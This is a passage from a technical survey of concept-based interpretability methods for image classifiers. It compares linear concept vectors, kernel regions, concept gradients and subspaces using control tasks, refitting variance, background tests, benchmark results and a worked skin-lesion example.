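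### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that represents each word of a sentence by a vector. The probes predicted the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

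| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the random one, so its small advantage is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech nonlinearly. Shrinking the hidden layer much reduced the probe's capacity to memorise and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to regularise such probes, did not help.

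Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes this method, arguing that control tasks are unnaturally easy. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best possible model for the control task just memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest description of the labels given the activations. This measure penalises complex probes and is meant to make tuning for selectivity unnecessary.

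A third objection is that control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe. Using selectivity to judge a probe assumes that only the probe can learn a random task, but a layer that makes words easy to identify also makes random word tags easy to learn. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

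Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two control tasks to test probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will make a patching experiment succeed. Success is more common at early positions in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one language model and 0.263 for another.

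Both controls also apply to image concepts if the class replaces the word or position. "Loop" covers five of the ten digits, so a matching control concept would be five digits drawn at random. An RBF probe that can separate the ten digit clusters should learn the random group about as well as "loop". Its high accuracy on "loop" would then show that the layer separates digits, but not whether it represents loops.

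The second control shuffles the concept labels within each class. For "loop" this changes nothing, because all pictures of a given digit have the same label, so selectivity is zero by construction. The heartbeat concepts suit this control better because they are finer than the network's classes.

### Refitting with new negatives

Wenkmann and Garreau measured how much both CAVs and regions change with the random negatives. A kernel classifier is a linear classifier in a larger feature space, into which the kernel implicitly maps each activation. The region therefore has a weight vector in that space, and the variance of this vector is comparable in form to that of a CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of negatives N from 10 to 300, with concepts such as "striped" and "dotted", and fitted a curve a/N + b to the variance. The table's estimates for regions come from five independent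 runs.

| Network and layer | Vector (logistic regression) | Region |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hidden layer 4 | 6.72/N + 0.0788 | 2.91/N + 0.0168 |
| CLIP, hidden layer 8 | 4.81/N + 0.0731 | 1.09/N + 0.0135 |
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 3.3/N + 0.0225 |
| ResNet-50, layer 3 | 5.58/N + 0.0643 | 1.43/N + 0.0107 |

The smaller numbers for regions don't show that regions are more stable, because the two weight vectors are in different spaces with different units. The shapes of the curves are easier to compare. At hidden layer 4 of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the constant b overtakes a/N at about 173 negatives for the region and 85 for the vector, after which adding negatives helps less and less. Going from 100 to 300 negatives cuts the region's fitted variance from 0.046 to 0.027, a fall of 42 per cent, whereas a pure 1/N curve would fall by 67 per cent.

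Taken literally, a nonzero b means that regions fitted to different negatives would keep differing no matter how many negatives each had. Wenkmann and Garreau's theory doesn't predict this, because it bounds the region's variance by a constant divided by N, which goes to zero as N grows. But their proof is for a classifier that has no constant term, gives positives and negatives equal total weight, and keeps the strength of its penalty fixed. The bound doesn't cover the standard support vector classifier, which fixes the cap C on each example's weight, so its penalty becomes relatively weaker as examples are added.

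The floor could also be an artefact of fitting a simple curve over a short range. In theory, the variance of the difference of means is exactly proportional to 1/N, yet its fitted curve at layer 2 of ResNet-50 has b = 0.0106. An experiment with 3,000 negatives would help settle this for CLIP's layer 4, where the variance should be about 0.018 if the floor is real and 0.001 if it isn't.

The effect on individual pictures seems modest. With an RBF kernel, the variance of a picture's score, before the constant is added, can't exceed the variance of the whole weight vector. At N = 300 the standard deviation is therefore at most about √0.027 = 0.16, while training pushes the scores of positives towards 1 or more and those of negatives towards −1 or less. Pictures near the boundary can still change sides, and a user can find them by refitting the region 20 times and counting how often each picture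 falls inside.

With enough negatives, class scores may vary less for regions than for vectors. At layer 2 of ResNet-50, the fitted variance with N negatives was 0.193/N for the TCAR score, with practically no floor, and 0.0396/N + 0.00134 for the TCAV score. The variances are similar at 100 negatives, but at 300 they are 0.0006 for TCAR and 0.0015 for TCAV. One reason could be that few pictures lie exactly on a region's boundary, while many can have a sensitivity close to zero. The evidence is thin, however. The curve printed for TCAR at layer 3 is identical to one printed for a type of vector, which suggests a copying error. In a network that predicts income from census data, the TCAR score had a floor for "male" but almost none for "female".

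*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the count of positive sensitivities with a smooth vote. A strongly positive sensitivity counts as nearly 1, a strongly negative one as nearly 0, and one close to zero as about a half. Assuming normally distributed sensitivities, they show that a single vector trained on all the examples can match the average score of several vectors trained on separate portions, with no larger variance. This conflicts with Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to split the examples over several runs. Concept gradients could use the same smooth vote, since their class score also counts signs.

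Refitting takes more computing time for regions, where it grows with the square of N, than for vectors, where it grows in proportion to N. Results that are stable across refits can still be wrong. If most of the cow pictures show grass, a classifier that relies on grass to detect cows will do so in every refit.

### High accuracy without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a vector captures the intended concept, and they show that accuracy is a poor measure of it. They trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object, such as "dog", "car" and "building", on a late layer of ResNet-50. Each probe had 50 positive and 50 negative training pictures and 200 test pictures. Every probe fitted its training examples perfectly.

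They then trained a second probe for each concept without using any pictures of it. For "horse", the positives were pictures without a horse that the first probe had wrongly accepted. The second probes reached 74 per cent accuracy on the real concepts, compared with 81 per cent for the first. The average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was .62, higher than the .44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". The researchers conclude that much of a probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept, such as pasture for horses.

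The experiment probably overstates this. The false positives came from the first probe, so the second was bound to learn some of what the first responds to. Some of that overlap could be legitimate. If the false positives for "horse" show donkeys, a probe trained on them learns to detect manes and long faces, which horses also have.

A second test supports the conclusion more directly. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random scenes, the accuracy of the standard probes fell from .829 to .551, close to guessing. Averaging each channel over the picture before training helped only a little (.848 and .571). Probes trained to match the object's outline were much less accurate on ordinary pictures (.633), but fell only to .590 with random backgrounds. Pasted backgrounds are unusual for the network too, so some of the drop may come from the network failing to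 recognise the object. But on ordinary pictures, only 16 per cent of the positive evidence for the standard probes came from inside the object's outline. For "building", the probes often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested only linear probes, but a curved boundary would not solve the problem, because the RBF kernel measures distance over the whole activation, including the parts that respond to the background. Crabbé and van der Schaar's bird scores were robust to a change of background, but that network had learned to recognise the birds themselves. A user who fits regions to a general-purpose network should repeat both tests by fitting a second region to the first region's false positives and comparing accuracy on normal and random backgrounds.

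### Correlated concepts

Sometimes the misleading feature is another concept that the user also cares about. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement and studied it with generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes. They trained networks on three versions of the data:

- All combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common.
- Only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colours.
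- Red and triangles always appeared together.

The cosine similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, and in the third it was almost as high as the similarity between different vectors for the same concept. Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarity, so a vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

In the second version, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of the definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that it used colour, and call the score misleading. Perfect accuracy rules out a network that needs red to recognise a triangle, but the network could still have learned to treat red as extra evidence, because red was a reliable sign of a triangle in the training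 data. Testing the network on striped red squares, which never appeared in training, would show whether red raises the output.

Regions have the same problem, because it comes from the examples. If most of the red positives are triangles and few of the negatives are, the region for "red" will tend to include blue triangles. The user can check this by counting how many blue triangles fall inside it. If two regions use the same kernel, the user can also calculate the cosine similarity between their weight vectors in the feature space from the kernel values for pairs of their support vectors. Joint concept gradients don't help when two concepts always appear together, because their gradients are then nearly parallel.

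The choice of negatives can create entanglement too. Nicolson and colleagues tried to find medical concepts in a network that detects melanoma. Probes trained with random images as negatives were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures". Both had the same negatives, so both probably captured the difference between visible blood vessels and none. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors gave TCAV scores worth interpreting.

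They also found that layers can disagree. In the network for generated shapes, probes for shape concepts were over 93 per cent accurate at every layer tested, yet the TCAV scores indicated that "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. They recommend testing several layers. For regions and concept gradients, too, agreement between layers would be stronger evidence that the explanation describes the model than high accuracy at one layer.

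### Activations far from every example

Far from all the training examples, the sign of an RBF classifier's score depends only on the constant β, as the region fitted only to zebras showed. Unlike a linear classifier, an RBF classifier therefore gives every distant activation the same label, whatever its direction.

The distance at which this happens follows from the fitted weights. The positives' weights and the negatives' weights add up to the same total, A. If D is the distance from an activation to the nearest training example, the weighted sum of similarities lies between −A exp(−γD²) and A exp(−γD²). It can't change the sign of the score once

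D² > ln(A/|β|)/γ.

For the zebra-only region, A is 1.61, β is −0.40 and γ is 0.5, which gives D > 1.68. A tiger is 2 away from the nearest example, a lion or a cow, so the classifier would reject it even if the layer placed it at the same distance in another direction.

The default kernel width keeps typical distances within the kernel's range, but similarity falls quickly beyond them. If γd² is 2 for an average pair of training examples, an activation three times as far away has γd² = 18 and a similarity of about 0.00000002. Activations can be this far away if they come from kinds of images that the concept set doesn't cover, or if a user has shifted them artificially.

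A region with a negative β rejects pictures far from the concept set, which is often correct. With a positive β, a class of teapots could have a TCAR score of 1 for "striped", "furry" and "spotted", because teapots are far from a concept set of animal photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau's variance measure leaves out β, so a low variance doesn't rule this out.

Two signs of this failure are that the affected pictures' scores are all almost equal to β and that the class score is exactly 0 or 1. The user can also compare each picture's highest similarity to any training example with the same figure for held-out pictures from the concept set. If the picture's similarity is lower than nearly all the held-out values, the result for that region should count as "unknown". A linear classifier has the opposite weakness, because it can be very confident about activations unlike anything in its training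 data.

### Removing or shifting a concept

The checks so far concern the classifier. To find out whether the network uses a concept, a researcher can change the activation and let the second half of the network, l, compute the output. For a direction u of length one, the activation without the concept is

h − (u · h)u.

Removing a concept subspace with orthonormal basis U from the activation h gives h − UUᵀh. In the earlier example of cows and grass, removing the grass number lowers the cow output only if the network uses it. The user should compare this effect with the effect of removing a random direction, or a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, because any large enough change will disturb the output.

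Choosing the wrong direction can make a concept the model doesn't use look important. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, the activation is (n, n) without stripes and (1 + n, n) with them, and the best detector points along (1, −1). Removing this direction turns a striped picture's activation into (n + 0.5, n + 0.5). The detector no longer finds stripes, but the second number has risen by 0.5. A zebra output equal to that number rises too, even though stripes never affected it. Where possible, a further check is to edit the picture itself, as Pahde and colleagues did when they inserted timestamps, and see whether the activation changes in the chosen direction.

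Shifts also need to be a sensible size. Nicolson and colleagues scaled their vectors down before adding them to activations, to keep the result within the range the network normally produces.

A region has no such simple operation. Following the concept density downhill from the tiger at (1, 1) leads to the centre (0, 0), where the slope is zero and the picture is on the boundary between striped and unstriped. Continuing in the same direction leads to the zebras. From a very stripy tiger at (1.5, 1.5), the density decreases outwards, away from all the examples and into the area where β determines the classification. The nearest clearly unstriped activations to the tiger at (1, 1) are those of lions and cows, both at a distance of 2, and moving to either changes the animal as well as the stripes.

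Removing the region's weight vector in the kernel's feature space, the apparent equivalent of removing a direction, usually gives a point that corresponds to no activation. With an RBF kernel, every activation has length 1 in the feature space because its similarity to itself is 1, and removing a component shortens it. In the four-animal layout, the tiger's length would fall from 1 to 0.90, so the second half of the network would have no activation to take as input. The researcher would have to choose a nearby activation instead, and the choice could affect the result.

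Hiding a concept from every probe is also harder than hiding it from linear probes. Linear erasure methods equalise the average activations of positives and negatives. In the four-animal layout these averages are already equal, so such a method would change nothing, and the RBF probe would still detect the stripes. Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 moves tigers and zebras to the centre but leaves lions and cows in place, so a probe that measures distance from the centre still separates the two groups.

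Removing the second number altogether erases stripes for every probe, but it also gives tigers the same activation as lions, and zebras the same as cows. When a concept is a list of classes, as in the digit experiments, complete erasure always removes information about the classes too, because the class determines the concept. A drop in accuracy afterward therefore can't show whether the network used the concept.

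### Interventions through a nonlinear map

One way around these difficulties is to map activations into new coordinates with a nonlinear, invertible function, change the coordinate that represents the concept, and apply the inverse. But a flexible enough function can make almost any claim about the network pass the test.

Suppose a researcher claims that the network determines whether an animal is striped and whether it is a cat, then combines the two answers. They build a map that takes the tiger's activation to (striped, cat), the zebra's to (striped, not cat), the lion's to (not striped, cat) and the cow's to (not striped, not cat). Changing "striped" to "not striped" for the tiger and mapping back gives the lion's activation. The network then outputs "lion", as it would if the claim were true.

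But there are three ways to split four animals into two pairs, and any two of them together identify the animal. The researcher could have used the meaningless grouping "tigers and cows against zebras and lions" instead of stripes, and the test would still have succeeded. It succeeds because the map always leads back to a real animal's activation, which the network already classifies correctly, so it gives no evidence that the network calculates either grouping.

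The test becomes informative again if the map must be linear. In this layout, "cat" is the sign of h₁ and "tiger or cow" is the sign of h₂, so a linear map can give each its own coordinate, but no linear map can do this for "striped". The test therefore rejects the claim about stripes. This result is consistent with a layer that stores the other two features, from which stripes can be computed.

A network may use a concept that it represents nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss it. A researcher who needs a nonlinear map can choose its form and size in advance, fit it on some classes and test it on others. They can also run the whole procedure on random groupings of the classes. If the random groupings pass as well, the test provides no evidence for the concept.

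## Choosing between a vector, a region, a gradient and a subspace

Regions and concept gradients need more checking than vectors do, so it matters how much accuracy they add on the networks people use now. Crabbé and van der Schaar ran their comparison in 2022 on two small networks and one larger image classifier. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, who proposed neither method, also compared linear and nonlinear probes in *SWORDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for removing concepts from image representations.

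### Linear and nonlinear probes on faces and skin lesions

The experiments used three large image networks trained without class labels: CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. Each turns a picture into 768 numbers at its last layer. The concepts were 39 attributes of celebrity faces, such as "bald" and "smiling", from the CelebA dataset, and four artefacts in photographs of skin lesions (dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers) from the ISIC dataset. The target was 500 positives and 500 negatives per concept. The experiments tested the probes on held-out pictures from splits of 19,867 faces and 772 lesions.

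There were two linear probes, a support vector machine and logistic regression, and two nonlinear ones, an RBF support vector classifier and TabPFN, a pretrained network that classifies small tables of data without tuning. The benchmark measures detection by AUC, another name for AUROC, which is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive gets the higher score. These are the averages over concepts:

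| Pictures | Network | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | RBF | TabPFN | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | DINOv2 | .88 | .88 | .88 | .88 | .83 |
| Faces | CLIP | .90 | .90 | .90 | .90 | .85 |
| Faces | SigLIP | .91 | .91 | .91 | .91 | .86 |
| Lesions | DINOv2 | .91 | .91 | .91 | .91 | .86 |

The choice between linear methods mattered far more than the choice between a flat and a curved boundary. The nonlinear probes won on slightly more concepts, but Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that neither the linear support vector machine nor logistic regression differs significantly from them. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-concept differences between two probes by size and checks whether the larger differences mostly favor one probe.

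The paper's p-values for faces don't quite support that. Three of the 12 comparisons fall below .05, where chance would produce 0.6 on average. Two comparisons, both on DINOv2, remain significant after a strict correction for running 12 tests. These are linear support vector machine against TabPFN and logistic regression against RBF. The paper doesn't report which probe did better in either case. But the average AUCs agree to two decimals, so they differ by less than .01, which few users would notice.

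The test could not have found a significant difference for lesions, because with four concepts the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = .125, which occurs when one probe scores higher on all four. For example, a logistic regression trained on sparse autoencoder features averaged .84 on the lesions with DINOv2, well below the RBF probe's .91, and the p-value was still .125.

A non-significant result therefore can't show that two probes are equally good. To show that, a user needs a confidence interval for the difference and has to decide how large a difference would matter. The face results come close to showing equality because there are 39 concepts and the averages nearly coincide. The lesion results show only that any large gap on those four concepts didn't appear in the average.

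### Why the 2022 results looked different

Layer width is probably the main reason. In 2022, regions had their clearest lead over vectors in layers with 5 to 32 activations, while the benchmark's layers have 768. Tětková and colleagues also found little difference between vectors and regions at a width of 768.

The probes were also tuned differently. Crabbé and van der Schaar report no tuning of their linear probes. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried 20 penalty strengths for theirs and chose one using 100 validation examples. The RBF probe was tuned more thoroughly, with 105 combinations of settings and five-fold cross-validation, but still did not outperform the linear probes. This makes the tie more convincing, because any unfairness in the tuning would have favoured the RBF probe.

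Third, the 2022 figures are accuracies and the benchmark's are AUCs. Only accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so a linear probe with a good direction but a badly placed threshold looks worse in the 2022 figures. But AUC shows more clearly when a concept needs a curved boundary. In the four-animal layout, every linear probe has an AUC of exactly .5, because the tigers and zebras lie symmetrically around the lions and cows in any direction, while the best linear probe still reaches 75 per cent accuracy. The choice of metric matters more for TCAR, which counts pictures inside a boundary and so needs a good threshold.

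The concepts could matter too. For digits, each concept was a list of classes that the network had learned to keep apart. Different people can share a face attribute, and some attributes, such as "attractive", are matters of opinion. If the labels are noisy, they limit how well any probe can score, which would partly explain the tie.

These comparisons changed several things at once, so they don't show how much each change contributed. They do suggest a tuned linear probe as the default for a yes-or-no attribute in the wide last layer of a large network, where it is likely to detect the concept about as well as a region does. The benchmark doesn't cover earlier layers or concepts such as the days of the week.

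### Whether the gap grows with depth

Crabbé and van der Schaar found linear probes furthest behind in the last layers, whereas Bai and colleagues found that they did best there. In Bai and colleagues' tests on bird pictures, the accuracy of their CAVs and attribute recall rose almost steadily towards the end of the network, and concept gradients did worst at the final layer.

Part of the conflict disappears once we distinguish the gap between two probes from the performance of one of them. A linear probe can improve with depth while an RBF probe improves faster, so the gap between them can still grow.

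The gaps aren't comparable either. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted the same kind of RBF classifier at every layer, whereas Bai and colleagues' concept model has fewer trainable layers the later the layer it starts from. Bai and colleagues' gap is therefore zero by construction at the final layer, where an RBF classifier could still find a curved boundary.

The remaining disagreement comes mostly from differences between the networks. The last layers were narrow relative to the number of classes in the digit network, but not in the bird networks. On birds, the two groups of researchers disagree little, since the region classifiers led by only two points at the last layer of ResNet-50. Depth alone is therefore a poor guide. A user learns more from comparing the layer's width with the number of classes and running both probes on that layer.

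### What a user can do with each object

When probes are equally accurate, the choice comes down to what the user wants to do next.

| Task | Vector | Region | Concept gradient | Subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two concepts | Angle between them | Share of pictures in both | Angle, separately for each picture | Principal angles |
| Explain why a picture counts as a positive | Its score along the vector | The most similar examples | The concept model's score | Its coordinates |
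| Rank concepts for one prediction | Sensitivity, in arbitrary units | Not from membership alone | Change in output per unit of concept | Greatest sensitivity, without a sign |
| Add more of the concept | Add a multiple of the vector | Follow the density uphill, up to its peak | Follow a direction that changes with the picture | Choose a target inside the subspace |
| Remove the concept | Subtract the projection | No simple operation | No simple operation | Subtract the projection |

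The angle between two concept vectors depends as much on the fitting method as on the network. For each face attribute, Zaigrajew and colleagues found the other attribute whose vector was most similar. With DINOv2, the average of these highest cosine similarities was .17 for linear support vector machines and .82 for differences of means, on the same pictures and labels. Of the training faces with a moustache, 99.96 per cent are male. The differences of means for "moustache" and "goatee" therefore both include most of what distinguishes men from women, while a support vector machine can leave out what the two attributes share. Two researchers could disagree about whether a network confuses two concepts because their software defaults to different fitting methods.

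A region is best for looking at examples. A user can list the examples inside it, find those near the boundary, and see which members of the concept set each one resembles. A subspace is better for locating an example among several values of a concept, for instance by placing a sentence near Tuesday in the weekday plane.

Concept gradients suit questions about one prediction. Bai and colleagues also tested them on Animals with Attributes 2, a set of 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, using the 60 attributes that are visible in pictures. They listed the ten highest-ranked attributes for randomly chosen pictures and saw none that contradicted the animal. They judged this by eye, and like the bird benchmark, the test doesn't distinguish whether an attribute is present from whether it mattered to the prediction.

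A probe's agreement with labels doesn't measure whether people understand the explanation, so measuring that takes an experiment with people. One group could see pictures sorted along a vector while another sees the examples nearest to a region, and both could then predict how the network will respond to an edited picture. The group that predicts better has the more useful explanation, regardless of which probe has the higher AUC.

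### The best detector is often a poor tool for removal

Vectors and subspaces are the only two of these objects with a simple removal operation, and *SWORDBENCH* mostly measures how well removal works. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's activations using pictures that carried the name of their own class, which made it sensitive to text. They then printed the word "husky" in transparent letters over photographs of cats, which lowered the classifier's accuracy on cats by 42 points (21 of 50 test pictures). Finally, they removed the "watermark" direction from the activations and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back.

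| Direction removed | AUC for detecting the watermark | Lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | .99 | 17% |
| Difference of means | .98 | 60% |
| Main axis of the differences between each picture and its watermarked copy | .83 | 100% |

The method that was worst at detecting the watermark was the best at removing it, which fits Pahde and colleagues' finding that the direction that detects a concept can differ from the one that adds it. But the third method needs exact pairs, the same picture with and without the watermark. When the watermark was on different pictures from the clean ones, removing its direction gave lower accuracy than doing nothing.

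The ranking reversed on faces. The task was to classify faces as male or female, and the researchers measured the loss of accuracy on faces that lacked the removed concept. With DINOv2, removing the difference of means lowered accuracy by 15.3 points on average, while removing the support vector machine's direction lowered it by 0.02 points. This is because, as in the moustache example, removing the difference of means also removes the evidence for "male".

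For some concepts, removing a single direction recovered little accuracy, whichever method found it. Several linear methods perfectly detected one kind of image noise in SigLIP's activations, but removing the directions they found restored at most 7 per cent of the lost accuracy. The noise may have destroyed information that removing directions cannot restore, or its effect may spread over more than one direction. Removing a subspace would test the second possibility. Zaigrajew and colleagues left out methods that remove one direction after another, because the number of rounds needs tuning for each concept and each round can damage other concepts.

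### What each option costs

| | Labelled examples | Fitting | Numbers stored for a layer of 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | A few hundred on each side | 21 fits with 20 penalty strengths | 768 |
| Region | A few hundred, with several from every cluster | 526 fits with the benchmark's search | Up to 768,000 with 1,000 examples |
| Concept gradient | Thousands | Part of a network, retrained for each layer tried | All the retrained weights |
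| Subspace of d directions | More as d grows | A decomposition, plus a probe for each d tried | 768 × d |

For faces, the difference of means stabilised at about 300 examples on each side, while the linear support vector machine and logistic regression were still improving at 500. Bai and colleagues' bird dataset, with about 11,000 pictures, illustrates how much labelling a concept model can require.

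In the worst case, computing a region's kernel sum for a new picture takes 1,000 similarities over 768 numbers each, a thousand times the work of a vector. That is still little compared with running the network, so computing time is rarely a reason to reject a region. The retraining for concept gradients and the labelling are more serious burdens.

### A procedure by question

To test whether a layer encodes a concept, an analyst first decides how large a gap in held-out performance between a linear probe and an RBF probe would justify extra checking, for example 5 points. The analyst then tunes and fits both probes and computes a confidence interval for the gap.

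- If the whole interval lies below the limit, use the vector.
- If it lies above, use a region, or split the concept into narrower ones such as "tiger stripes" and "zebra stripes" and give each its own vector.
- If it straddles the limit, collect more test examples.

For a concept with many values, such as a weekday, start with a subspace.

*Does the prediction depend on the concept?* If the linear probe was good enough, you can test this by computing sensitivities along the vector and comparing them with those of random concept sets. If it wasn't, and there are enough labels for a concept model, you can use concept gradients, repeated with several random seeds. Either result needs to be confirmed by editing some pictures. A region's TCAR score doesn't measure this dependence.

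A researcher who wants to change a concept in a model can try several directions, including ones fitted to pairs of pictures with and without the concept, and judge each one by how it affects the output. This means measuring both the effect on pictures with the concept and the damage to pictures without it. If one direction isn't enough, the researcher can try a subspace.

If no removal works well, the network may need retraining. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared ways to correct image classifiers that rely on a misleading cue when there is little data and few counterexamples. One was to project out a concept vector, which takes little compute. Another was to penalise the network during training for its sensitivity to that vector. The most consistent method added copies of the training pictures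 with the cue or the object changed. It was also the only method compared that didn't need labels for the cue. Such labels are often missing, and an automatic tool for producing them worked poorly when counterexamples were scarce. All the methods were also hard to tune, because the validation set contained too few counterexamples.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a network classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. A doctor suspects that it treats a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. The layer under study has 768 dimensions.

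The doctor's colleague decides to use a region only if the RBF probe's accuracy is at least 5 points higher than the linear probe's, then fits both probes to 400 photographs with a ruler and 400 without. On 1,000 test photographs, the linear probe gets 910 right and the RBF probe 924. The RBF probe corrects 40 of the linear probe's mistakes and makes 26 new ones, so the gap of 1.4 points has a standard error of √(40 + 26)/1,000, or 0.8 points, and a 95 per cent interval from −0.2 to 3.0. The colleague keeps the vector because the whole interval lies below 5, which is more useful to know than that the gap isn't significant.

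The TCAV score of "ruler" for the malignant class is .88, while 20 random concept sets give scores between .35 and .70. This suggests that the output depends on rulers, so the colleague checks by pasting a ruler into each of 100 benign photographs that lack one. The network classifies 8 of them as malignant before the edit and 38 after.

The colleague tries four candidates for removing the effect. One is a pair of directions found by principal component analysis of the differences between 200 other photographs and their copies with a ruler. The colleague will accept losing at most one point of accuracy on photographs without rulers.

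| Removed from the activation | False alarms among the 100 edited photographs | Share of the extra false alarms removed | Accuracy without rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 | 0% | 85.0% |
| Two random directions | 38 | 0% | 85.0% |
| Linear support vector machine's vector | 26 | 40% | 84.8% |
| Difference of means | 14 | 80% | 81.0% |
| Two directions from the pairs | 11 | 90% | 84.5% |

Removing the difference of means lowers accuracy by 4 points, which is too much to accept. Removing the support vector machine's vector does little harm to accuracy but leaves more than half of the 30 extra false alarms. Removing the two-dimensional subspace eliminates 27 of them and lowers accuracy by half a point. The colleague therefore uses the support vector machine's vector to find photographs with rulers and the subspace to remove their effect. Before anyone relies on the correction, the colleague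 repeats the last test on 100 new photographs, because the subspace was chosen for its results on the original ones.
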